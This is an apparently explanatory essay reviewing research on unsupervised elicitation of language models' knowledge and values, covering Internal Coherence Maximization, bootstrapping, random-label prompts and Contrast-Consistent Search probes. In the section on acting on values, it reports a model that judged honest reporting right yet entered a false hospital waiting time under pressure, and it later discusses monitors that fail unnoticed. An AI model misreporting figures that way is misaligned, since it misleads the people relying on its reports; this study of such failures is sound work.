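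A judge from the same model family might also favor some answers for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. When the two scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". The researchers found the same leanings in the pretrained models' word probabilities.

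Christian and colleagues studied only Llama and Gemma, but if Claude models share leanings of this kind, a Claude judge could favor an assistant whose training labels all came from a Claude base model. Part of this advantage would cancel out because the human-label assistant started from the same base model. Still, the pattern of results would fit such a bias, since the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety, where quality is partly a matter of taste, and worse on mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code. Scores from human judges or another company's reward model would help tell the two explanations apart.

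People also wrote the task description. "Helpful, harmless, and honest" specifies one of the many standards by which a base model could compare two responses, and ICM then works out how that standard applies to each pair. This only works if the words evoke a clear concept in the model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives limited control over the resulting behavior and still needs a human-written description or constitution (a list of principles for the assistant). They propose using ICM to label which response follows a given constitution more closely, with people checking that the model interprets the principles as intended. People would still choose the values, but they would write a page of text and audit the model's interpretation instead of making thousands of judgments.

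### Eliciting moral judgments

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral questions directly. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B, and three sources of questions:

- Norm Bank is a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The researchers sampled 2,024.
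- ETHICS has more than 130,000 short scenarios grouped by moral framework. The researchers took 1,024 each for commonsense morality, deontology (is this a reasonable excuse?), justice (does this person deserve what they claim?) and utilitarianism (which of two experiences is more pleasant?).
- A set of 8,094 statements combines 38 claims drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, to test whether a model grants every group the same rights.

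On Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time for all four models. With zero-shot prompting, Llama 3.1 8B was barely better than chance and the 70B model reached about 75%. ICM also beat the models' post-trained chat versions, even when the chat versions had human-labeled examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. However, the researchers describe the human-label runs as starting from chat models and the ICM runs as starting from base models, so the labels were not the only difference.

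The gains on ETHICS varied by framework. The table gives some of the accuracies that the paper reports, in percent.

| Framework | Model | Base model, zero-shot | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 86 |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67 | 96 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58 | about 80 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 70B | under 80 | 94 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 60 |
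| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49 | 60 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 82 |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but the prompt's wording may also contribute. In their sample item, the question is which statement is "more useful", but the model then has to judge whether one is "more pleasant", which is a different concept.

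The high scores also call for some caution. Norm Bank incorporates the commonsense part of ETHICS, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent. ETHICS was public before any of the four models existed, and the researchers do not test whether the models had seen its answers. Its creators recruited English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain and discarded scenarios on which these participants disagreed. An accuracy of 96% therefore means close agreement with one population on cases its members found clear.

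### The bias test

For the rights statements, a model makes an error when it fails to affirm that a group has a right. The base models made errors on 12.0% of statements, the chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. The improvement was largest for groups defined by appearance, continent of origin, race and socioeconomic status, and smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

Each statement comes in two wordings, one describing an ideal ("should have the right to own property") and one describing the present ("have the right to own property"). A supporter of human rights would accept every ideal statement, so a model that answered True to everything would get a perfect score. This is a concern in a test of ICM, which can drift toward giving every example the same label. In the present-tense wording, 7 of the 38 claims describe violations, such as "are held in slavery", so answering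 True throughout would give an 18% error rate.

The present-tense wording creates a different problem, because someone who denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be reporting a fact about North Korea, yet the test counts this as bias. The 213 versions of each claim also differ only in the group they name. Once most versions have the same label, that label becomes easy to predict for the rest, and ICM favors labels that are easy to predict. Its lower error rate may therefore show that it applies a rule uniformly, which is useful, but not that the base model was free of prejudice.

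The preprint also describes training a reward model on about 199,000 Norm Bank examples, starting from 4,000 ICM labels. The reward model agreed with human judgments 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, a rate close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the first reward model won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-label reward model, but the paper does not identify the judge. The version that Alizadeh and colleagues published in conference proceedings omits this experiment.

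### Recognizing a value and acting on it

Labeling moral claims only requires a model to recognize which judgments fit a value. An assistant also needs that value to guide its behavior. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that many moral evaluations conflate predicting people's judgments with reasoning well about morality. These evaluations also tend to present scenarios with the morally relevant facts already picked out, so the model doesn't have to identify them.

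*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* provides evidence that ICM elicits recognition. The study used one base model, Llama 3.1 70B, to label survey answers as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent would give them. With those labels in its prompt, the post-trained version predicted each group's answers with 81.9% accuracy on average, compared with 81.0% when the prompt contained the correct labels. Democrats and Republicans disagree on many of these questions, so the base model can't hold both sets of opinions and must have learned what each group tends to say. In a similar test on 13 countries, the method did less well for some, with no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia. The researchers suggest that pretraining text represents some populations poorly.

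Alizadeh and colleagues named no group in their prompts, so their labels may reflect the base model's own default. That default is a prediction about how a text is likely to continue, and most writing about feeding a neighbor's dog expired meat condemns it. A model could accurately predict that condemnation whether or not an assistant built from it would behave well.

Post-trained models often fail to act on values they express. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten leading models a values questionnaire and 3,000 requests for advice based on Reddit posts. The values the models reported correlated only weakly with those behind their choices (*r* = 0.3). The 55 human participants were not much more consistent (*r* = 0.4). *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that models wrote dialogue that departed from their stated values, even when they reasoned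 explicitly first.

Wen and colleagues trained their assistants with reinforcement learning that rewarded what the assistants wrote, not just how they labeled examples. However, RewardBench prompts rarely give an assistant anything to gain by behaving badly. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) introduced 248 scenarios that do. In one, a hospital administrator named Dana must report emergency-room waiting times, and her job depends on a bonus that would be lost if she reported the true figure. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure of 38 minutes, but when the prompt put the model in Dana's position, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

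In the scenarios that passed the study's screening, about one in five of this model's choices was the action it had judged wrong. This rate was higher than in matched scenarios without the pressure. Reasoning about the stakes before acting made such choices less common, but it also made the model more likely to follow written rules that harmed someone else.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared two assistants built from the same Llama 3.1 base weights. Meta's version had a gap between judgment and action, while the test detected none in the Allen Institute's Tülu 3. Moral labels elicited from the base weights would be the same for both assistants, so no one could use them to predict which assistant would act on its judgment.

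## How much of the gain simple prompting recovers

ICM has several parts, and any of them might account for its scores. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues built cheaper methods out of those parts and tested them on the same datasets and Llama models. They separated five components:

1. **Random labels.** ICM starts from eight randomly labeled examples, which may already make the task clearer to the model.
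2. **Bootstrapping.** The model's predictions from one round become the examples in the prompts for the next.
3. **Confident bootstrapping.** Only the predictions the model is surest of go into the next prompts, so it labels easy cases before hard ones.
4. **Logical consistency.** The method corrects labels that contradict each other.
5. **Mutual predictability.** ICM searches for labels that the model can infer from one another.

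The researchers tried combinations of the first four and left out mutual predictability, the expensive one. They report how much of a gap each method recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{golden} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

On GSM8K-verification, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 51% zero-shot, 61% with four randomly labeled examples in the prompt, and at best about 68% with golden-labeled examples. Random labels therefore recovered 10 of the 17 points gained with golden labels, or 59%.

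### Random labels in the prompt

The researchers made random-label prompts by drawing examples from the training set and marking half of them True and half False, regardless of their content. In the main comparison, each prompt had only two examples. Across GSM8K-verification, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, these prompts recovered 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and many-shot prompting with golden labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within a point of few-shot prompting with golden labels.

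This is cleaner evidence of elicitation than ICM's own results, because the labels contain no information about the right answers and no training takes place.

The effect was known before ICM. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered nearly all the models' scores by 0 to 5 points.

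Min and colleagues tested what the examples contribute by corrupting one feature at a time. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels, the model did about as well as with no examples, or worse. The model apparently uses the examples to work out what sort of text to expect, which answers are allowed, and that an answer should follow each text. It has already learned from pretraining that a glowing review goes with the word "positive".

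There are some large exceptions to these averages. In the worst case, a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that how much correct labels help depends on the setup, including how wordy the prompt template is and how large the model is. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels. Small models mostly kept giving their original answers, while large ones followed the flipped examples and scored well below 50%. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also examines small models' inability to follow flipped labels.

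So a large model can learn a rule from the labels in its prompt if they follow one. Random labels do little harm, perhaps because they follow no rule and the model relies on its existing understanding of the task instead.

Random-label prompts don't always help. On author gender, they did significantly worse than zero-shot prompting. On GSM8K-verification, accuracy with random labels peaked at four examples, while accuracy with golden labels kept improving up to 16. Bootstrapping was meant to get that remaining improvement without golden labels.

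### Bootstrapping

The procedure that Shrivastava and colleagues used for their main results has two rounds:

1. Have the model label a random subset of the training set zero-shot.
2. Build prompts from eight of those predictions at a time, four True and four False.
3. Use these prompts to label a different random subset.
4. Put 128 of the new predictions into the prompt for each test question.

The zero-shot predictions only have to be good enough to improve the next batch. Starting from prompts with random labels instead of zero-shot predictions made little difference, and extra rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points.

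For fine-tuning, the final prompts had 32 examples. The model labeled 512 training examples, trained on them, and then labeled the next 512 with its updated weights, continuing until it had gone through the whole training set three times. In a random-label version, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the predictions it made after seeing random labels, not on the labels themselves.

The strongest simple method added a consistency step after each round, similar to the one in scalable ICM. The step assigns True to the claim that the model rates most likely to be true, and gives related claims labels consistent with it. If the model predicts that none of the solutions to a math problem is correct, the step labels them all False.

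The researchers enforced consistency only on the training data. In real use, a test question might come with a single candidate answer. The GSM8K test set also has exactly one right and one wrong solution per problem, so enforcing consistency there would give the model extra help.

| Method | Share of the prompting gap recovered | Share of the fine-tuning gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random-label prompts | 53–93% | 62–96% |
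| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Confidence mattered little. Keeping only the 64 most confident True and 64 most confident False predictions out of 512 helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after two rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping. Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions corrected for consistency, without any bootstrapping, almost matched golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K-verification, though not on TruthfulQA.

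These results suggest that ICM's search is unnecessary on these benchmarks. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping may increase it indirectly. The model assigns each new label a high probability given a set of earlier labels, so the labels tend to be predictable from one another even though bootstrapping never scores the whole set.

Qiu and colleagues make a version of this argument precise. In their setup, the model labels examples one after another, drawing each label at random from its own probabilities with all the earlier labels in the prompt. By the chain rule, it produces any complete set of labels with exactly that set's joint probability, so coherent sets come up more often. They prove that this remains approximately true if the draws are slightly more or less random than the model's own probabilities. Shrivastava and colleagues always took the more likely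 label and started each round with a fresh prompt, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their method, but it makes the similarity between the labels from bootstrapping and ICM unsurprising.

### Thirty thousand examples instead of two thousand

The fine-tuning results above come from training sets of about 2,000 examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 30,000. The extra data raised accuracy by about 10 points with golden labels. It helped less with self-generated labels, and in most cases not at all. Some runs collapsed to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data.

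The collapse probably has to do with how often the model relabels. With 512 examples per round, a pass over 2,048 examples takes four rounds and a pass over 30,000 takes about 59, so a small drift in the labels has many more chances to compound. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse. The larger set still didn't improve bootstrapping or random-label prompts with consistency, so instability can't fully explain why the extra data didn't help.

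A simpler explanation is that adding more of the model's own labels repeats its existing judgments. If it misjudges a fifth of the examples, 2,000 self-generated labels contain 400 mistakes and 30,000 contain 6,000, and many of them will be the same kinds of mistake. Golden labels differ from the model's labels in exactly those cases. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the larger runs probably teach the model something new. This fits Donoway and colleagues' account, in which elicitation needs only a few examples. It is also the most direct sign in the ICM work of where elicitation stops and teaching begins.

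It is less clear what the model learned from the extra golden labels. On Alpaca, it could have learned the annotators' tastes, and on GSM8K-verification, the typical errors of the language models that wrote the solutions. Learning either would raise the test score without making the model much better at judging responses or mathematics in general.

The result also shows that the golden-label scores ICM matched were only the best the Llama models did with about 2,000 examples, and that the models could do better. Wen and colleagues expected their method to keep improving with more data, since unlabeled examples are practically unlimited. Going from 512 to 5,000 ICM-labeled pairs did improve their reward models, by 6 points with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Neither group tested ICM with 30,000 examples, so it might do better there than the simple methods did, but it would need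 a source for the extra information.

### Four problems with the original experiments

In ICM's published code, prompts ended with a space. Llama's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the front of the word that follows, so in ordinary text a separate space usually comes before a number. The model continued "The capital of France is" with Paris, but when a space was added to the end, it continued with a distance in kilometers from Spain. Removing the space improved zero-shot scores a little and random-label scores more.

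A low starting score makes any method's gain look larger, as the author-gender task shows. Wen and colleagues reported about 65% for zero-shot prompting and 80% for many-shot prompting with golden labels, but Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%. They are not sure why their results differ, but suspect that the prompt format is part of the reason. With their figures, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 3. The base model is still far better than the human annotators at this task, but zero-shot prompting brings out most of its ability without any labels.

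The same problem makes it hard to compare ICM directly with the simple methods. The ICM scores in the comparison come from the original paper, whose prompts may have lowered them.

Wen and colleagues describe their consistency rule for TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule Wen and colleagues actually used leaked information from the answer key, because it required two answers to a question to get the same label if their golden labels match and opposite labels if they don't.

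One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. Four of the proposed answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, are false according to the answer key. Suppose the model gives these claims probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 of being true (the numbers are invented). If each claim is judged separately, Saint Petersburg would wrongly be labeled True. The paper's rule would allow this, since only one answer is labeled True.

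The rule based on the key allows only all True or all False. If we treat the four judgments as independent, the probability of all True is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.60, or 0.00015, and the probability of all False is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40, or about 0.32. The method therefore picks all False, which corrects the mistake. The model needed to know only that London, Rome and Moscow are capitals, because the key already grouped Saint Petersburg with them.

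Shrivastava and colleagues kept this rule to keep their results comparable, so their own consistency results on TruthfulQA may be too high as well. Random-label prompts and plain bootstrapping don't use the rule. The leak also can't explain all of ICM's success on TruthfulQA, because Wen and colleagues found that ICM did only moderately worse there without the consistency rule.

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca and author gender. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. With so few labels, 46% is indistinguishable from guessing. On author gender, accuracy reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%.

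Stopping at the peak would have given a much better result, but finding the peak requires correct labels. The ICM researchers confirmed that the settings matched those in the paper. Other researchers reported similar problems to Shrivastava and colleagues.

ICM's computation grows with the square of the number of labels, so labeling 256 examples takes at least about 33,000 predictions, and labeling 2,560 takes about 3.3 million. With Llama 3.1 70B on four Nvidia H200 processors, labeling 256 examples took hours. Bootstrapping labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes with prompts of up to 128 examples, and in a few minutes with prompts of up to 32. For this reason, Canavan and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their later experiments.

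### Replies and other reproductions

The ICM researchers have not answered these criticisms in their paper. In the revised version, also from January 2026, they still call mutual predictability the most important part of the method and do not cite the reexamination, perhaps because of the timing. The only other relevant statement is a comment under Wen and colleagues' forum post, where the mentor of the follow-up experiments expressed doubt about mutual predictability.

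Fabien Roger co-wrote both the revised ICM paper and the reexamination. Tianyi Alex Qiu, who also co-wrote the reexamination, wrote the theoretical paper on coherence with Shi Feng, who worked on ICM. These ties make it less likely that the critics misunderstood the method, but they also mean that no outside group has yet checked either set of results.

There is some evidence that ICM can work despite the failed reproduction. One of the original researchers replicated it on a Claude model, and Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, who had no part in the original work, obtained supporting results on moral judgment. *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), a community article about an independent implementation, reports that training on preferences derived from ICM labels raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen3-0.6B from 63.2% to 66.0%, a difference of 14 problems. Wen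 and colleagues did not use this model or benchmark.

The most extensive later test is *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, which Feng also co-wrote. It covers six models and four datasets about people's values and preferences. In most of the 24 combinations, ICM's labels recovered most of the gain from golden labels, but the smallest OLMo model did worse with them than with zero-shot prompting on three of the four datasets.

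That study also repeated the comparison with less coherent labels of equal accuracy. On the two opinion surveys, ICM's labels did about eight points better, and on one of them the less coherent labels were no better than no examples at all. The model answering the test questions was post-trained and already knew how to respond to an instruction, which may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that even random labels help. A base model can learn the format from badly labeled examples, but a post-trained model may have little left to gain except from the labels themselves.

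The study did not compare ICM with bootstrapping or random labels, so its results can't show whether ICM's search was worth the four to six hours each run took.

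## What self-labeling finds when truth is not the most salient concept

ICM and bootstrapping both favor labels that fit together, whether or not they are true. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 political claims, half from the left and half from the right, with true and false claims on each side. Labeling the accurate claims True gives a coherent set, but so does labeling the left-wing claims True. To use invented numbers, suppose the model typically gives a label a probability of 0.65 when the other labels follow accuracy and 0.90 when they follow politics. The sum of log probabilities, which ICM tries to maximize, is then about −431 for accuracy and −105 for politics, so the political labeling scores higher.

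In this example, politics is more salient than truth, meaning that the model more readily takes the examples to be about politics. ICM's consistency rules might not help, because a ranking by almost any concept satisfies the rule that A and B can't each be better than the other. Prompting for factual accuracy should help, but perhaps less as the labeled examples accumulate and suggest a different meaning for "True".

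### Contrast-Consistent Search

The problem is older than ICM. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. CCS was meant to uncover knowledge stored in a model even when the model's output is false.

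CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for each text, then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No". Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two texts would be their last word. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, then gives each text a probability *p* of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

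$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

where *x*⁺ is the "Yes" text and *x*⁻ the "No" text. The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, for confidence, is zero when at least one of them is zero. A probe that answers 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. Answering 0.5 to both texts is perfectly consistent but costs 0.25 for lack of confidence, and answering 0 to both is confident but costs 1 for inconsistency.

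The loss does not use the correct answers. It also does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues measured accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. Zero-shot prompting reached 67.2% after an adjustment that balanced the two answers, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS also held up when the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the unusual format. The result therefore may not show that CCS can recover what the model knows when its output is misleading.

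Burns and colleagues justified the method by arguing that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share.

### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Let *h*(*q*) be 1 if question *q* has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Then take the probe

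$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The probe's two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the probe is completely consistent and confident, and its loss is zero. For example, if the property is whether the question mentions an animal, the probe answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are whales fish?"

The theorem shows that such probes exist in principle, but not that training would find them or that a simple linear probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. In one experiment on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the added word instead, some with 100% accuracy. Two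 standard methods that don't use consistency, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the direction in which the data vary most), also learned to detect the word.

A more realistic version added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it's positive", again at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at classifying the reviews' sentiment. In a third version, the prompt described Alice, with examples, as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it didn't include her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice's rule on texts about companies, although PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

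These probes may not have been detecting Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film-review experiment, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. Either way, the probe was detecting something other than the tone of the review.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B with one term of the CCS loss at a time, using five datasets on which CCS was 87 to 100% accurate. Accuracy was 81 to 100% with only the confidence term, but 60 to 70% with only the consistency term. The confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 or 1, which draws the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. CCS therefore owes much of its success to finding a prominent feature. Truth is often prominent in these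 datasets because the two texts in each pair differ in little except that one is true and the other false.

### Does mutual predictability solve the problem?

Wen and colleagues cite this criticism of CCS and write that ICM addresses it by adding mutual predictability. ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 points on their three main benchmarks. But those benchmarks had no other concept that competed strongly with the intended one, so the scores can't show that ICM would label by truth when such a concept is present.

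Mutual predictability may be similar to the confidence term. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried a probe based on the same idea, and it did about as well as CCS. They explain that both methods favor a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin. A wide margin suggests that a feature is prominent, whether or not that feature is truth.

Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that better methods would avoid crude distractions like "Banana" but remain vulnerable to other people's beliefs. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text on the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so more consistency rules would not single out the model's own knowledge. ICM successfully predicted both Democrats' and Republicans' survey answers, which supports this point.

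### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. The hidden rule was that the poem mentioning the sun was always better. Llama 3.1 70B was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM's labels were no more accurate than chance.

The researchers conclude that ICM can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. The model could surely have spotted the word "sun", and labels based on it would have been easy to predict from one another. But nothing in the instruction or the unlabeled poems pointed to that rule rather than to rhyme, imagery or length. So a base model can have an ability that self-labeling doesn't bring out. A handful of correct labels could have revealed the rule, but ICM doesn't use any.

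The result is also weak evidence that the code did not accidentally pass correct labels to the model in the experiments with comparisons. If it had, ICM would presumably have done well on the poems too.

With no instruction to favor one concept, ICM may settle on whichever division of the examples is most prominent. A reader of Wen and colleagues' forum post ran a version of ICM on everyday moral dilemmas and regularly asked the model to explain its labels. By about the middle of the run, the explanation had settled on a division between restraint and self-care, and assertiveness and risk-taking for a moral end. The reader compared this to PCA. The test was informal and a model's explanation of its labels may be inaccurate, but the division is plausible and nobody had asked for it.

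### Adding a rival to truth

The poem test had a hidden rule but did not deliberately include a competing concept. Canavan and colleagues added competing concepts and checked which one each method followed. They compared zero-shot prompting, prompts with random labels, bootstrapped prompting, CCS, PCA and several new probes. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which a probe learns from correct labels on an easy task and is then tested on a harder one.

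For the first test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to each GSM8K problem, one correct and one incorrect, and asked whether the first was more correct than the second. They then made one of three changes, each of which favored a solution chosen at random:

- The prompt said, "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the solutions.
- One solution had unusual punctuation, such as exclamation points in place of periods.
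- One solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with the professor in the prompt. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the odd punctuation and within 2 with the change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that, of the three, agreement with a character is the most salient to the model and tense the least.

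The drop in the professor result doesn't prove that the methods were labeling by agreement instead of truth. Outside this dataset, a professor's answer is good evidence about a math problem, and the model had no information that this professor was guessing. Even if it was labeling by truth, it could reasonably defer to the professor on problems it couldn't solve. The labels are just as inaccurate under either explanation.

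The second test used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. In this data, a statement's political leaning is unrelated to its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers followed political leaning, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, all but one family of methods still gave answers that followed political leaning more closely than accuracy.

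Part of the reason may be that an 8B model doesn't know whether many of these statements are true. This is less likely to explain the third test, in which the model was prompted to judge whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, because a language model should usually be able to recognize that. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

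*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also reports that unsupervised methods did poorly on a dataset of computer commands, some of them malicious, even with equal numbers of safe and malicious examples. The paper attributes this to salient features that the researchers had not added, such as the length of the answer. Performance can fall further when nearly all the training examples belong to one class, though the effect varied by method and task.

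### Confidence where there is no correct answer

Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as answers to how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and used the larger Llama 3.1 70B to score every item. If the method had found truth, correct solutions should get high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions, which are neither true nor false, scores in between.

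With *G* for the scores on GSM8K, *P* for those on politics and μ for the average of each, they measured relative confidence as

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences among the math scores. Suppose half the math solutions score +4 and half −4. If the opinions score +1 or −1, relative confidence is 94%. If they also score +4 or −4, it is 50%, because the method is as sure about politics as about arithmetic. The last term catches a different failure. If all the math scores are near +3 and all the political ones near −3, with a spread of 1 either way, the result is 5%.

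No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, though some were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. CCS mostly separated math from politics, a coherent split that doesn't help judge answers in either domain. Bootstrapped prompting treated the opinions as factual claims and, as Canavan and colleagues report, classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

This last result shows how a self-labeling method can produce confident labels for questions that have no correct answer, since a consistent leaning in one round of labels easily carries over to the next.

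### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the methods more robust. One was to combine many probes, hoping that some would track truth even if the most prominent one didn't. They added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading directions from PCA. Since each probe could point either way, they reversed any that disagreed with the running total on more than half of the examples.

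The other remedy was to add correct labels from an easy task, in this case statements about which of two numbers is larger. People can check such labels even when they can't check the answers to the task they care about. In one method, the researchers gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task. In another, they trained a single probe on the easy labels and the CCS loss together.

On LIAR, only ensembles of PCA probes avoided following political leaning. They did not solve the problem on the news comments, and no method did reliably well across all the tests. This is not very surprising for combinations based on agreement, because if most of the probes partly reflect the same salient concept, they will outweigh the ones that track truth. Easy labels address that weakness, but a probe can learn something from number comparisons that doesn't carry over to political claims. These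 labels also come from outside the model, so a gain that depends on them is weaker evidence about what can be elicited from the model without labels.

The study did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model. The closest substitute is bootstrapped prompting, which was less affected by the rival concept on the news comments than the probes were. There is no direct evidence on whether ICM would do better or worse, but its search makes labels more predictable from one another, which should favor whichever concept is already easiest to predict.

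### Coherence as evidence of truthfulness

When self-generated labels match the answer key, the base model has a concept that agrees with the key on those examples, but that concept may not be truth. ICM rejected most of the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, but "common myth" may itself be a salient concept, because much of the text that mentions these misconceptions also debunks them. The reader who ran ICM on moral dilemmas also ran it on TruthfulQA, and the model described one group of answers as factually correct or carefully qualified and the other as myths or exaggerations. A model that labeled answers by how careful they sounded could do well on this benchmark.

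The harder case is a mistaken belief that most people share and few texts correct. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their simple methods may fail where human beliefs are wrong but consistent and salient, and they see no strong reason to expect these methods to elicit superhuman knowledge from a powerful base model. In a comment on Wen and colleagues' forum post, the mentor of the follow-up experiments raised a similar concern, that ICM's usefulness will depend on how well it works when a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

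A failure of this kind could easily go unnoticed. The researchers in all these studies detected failures by comparing the labels with an answer key, which the intended users of unsupervised methods won't have. ICM's score doesn't reveal such a failure, since in the example of the 1,000 political claims the wrong labeling scores higher than the right one. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The method could be inadequate without anyone finding out until it failed catastrophically.

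Researchers can run some checks without knowing the correct answers. If the labels change when a researcher changes the professor's answer, they depend on that answer, whether or not it is correct. Farquhar and colleagues recommend similar checks, using altered prompts and separate measurements of how well a method predicts the distracting feature. These checks only work for rival concepts that someone has thought to test.

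## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

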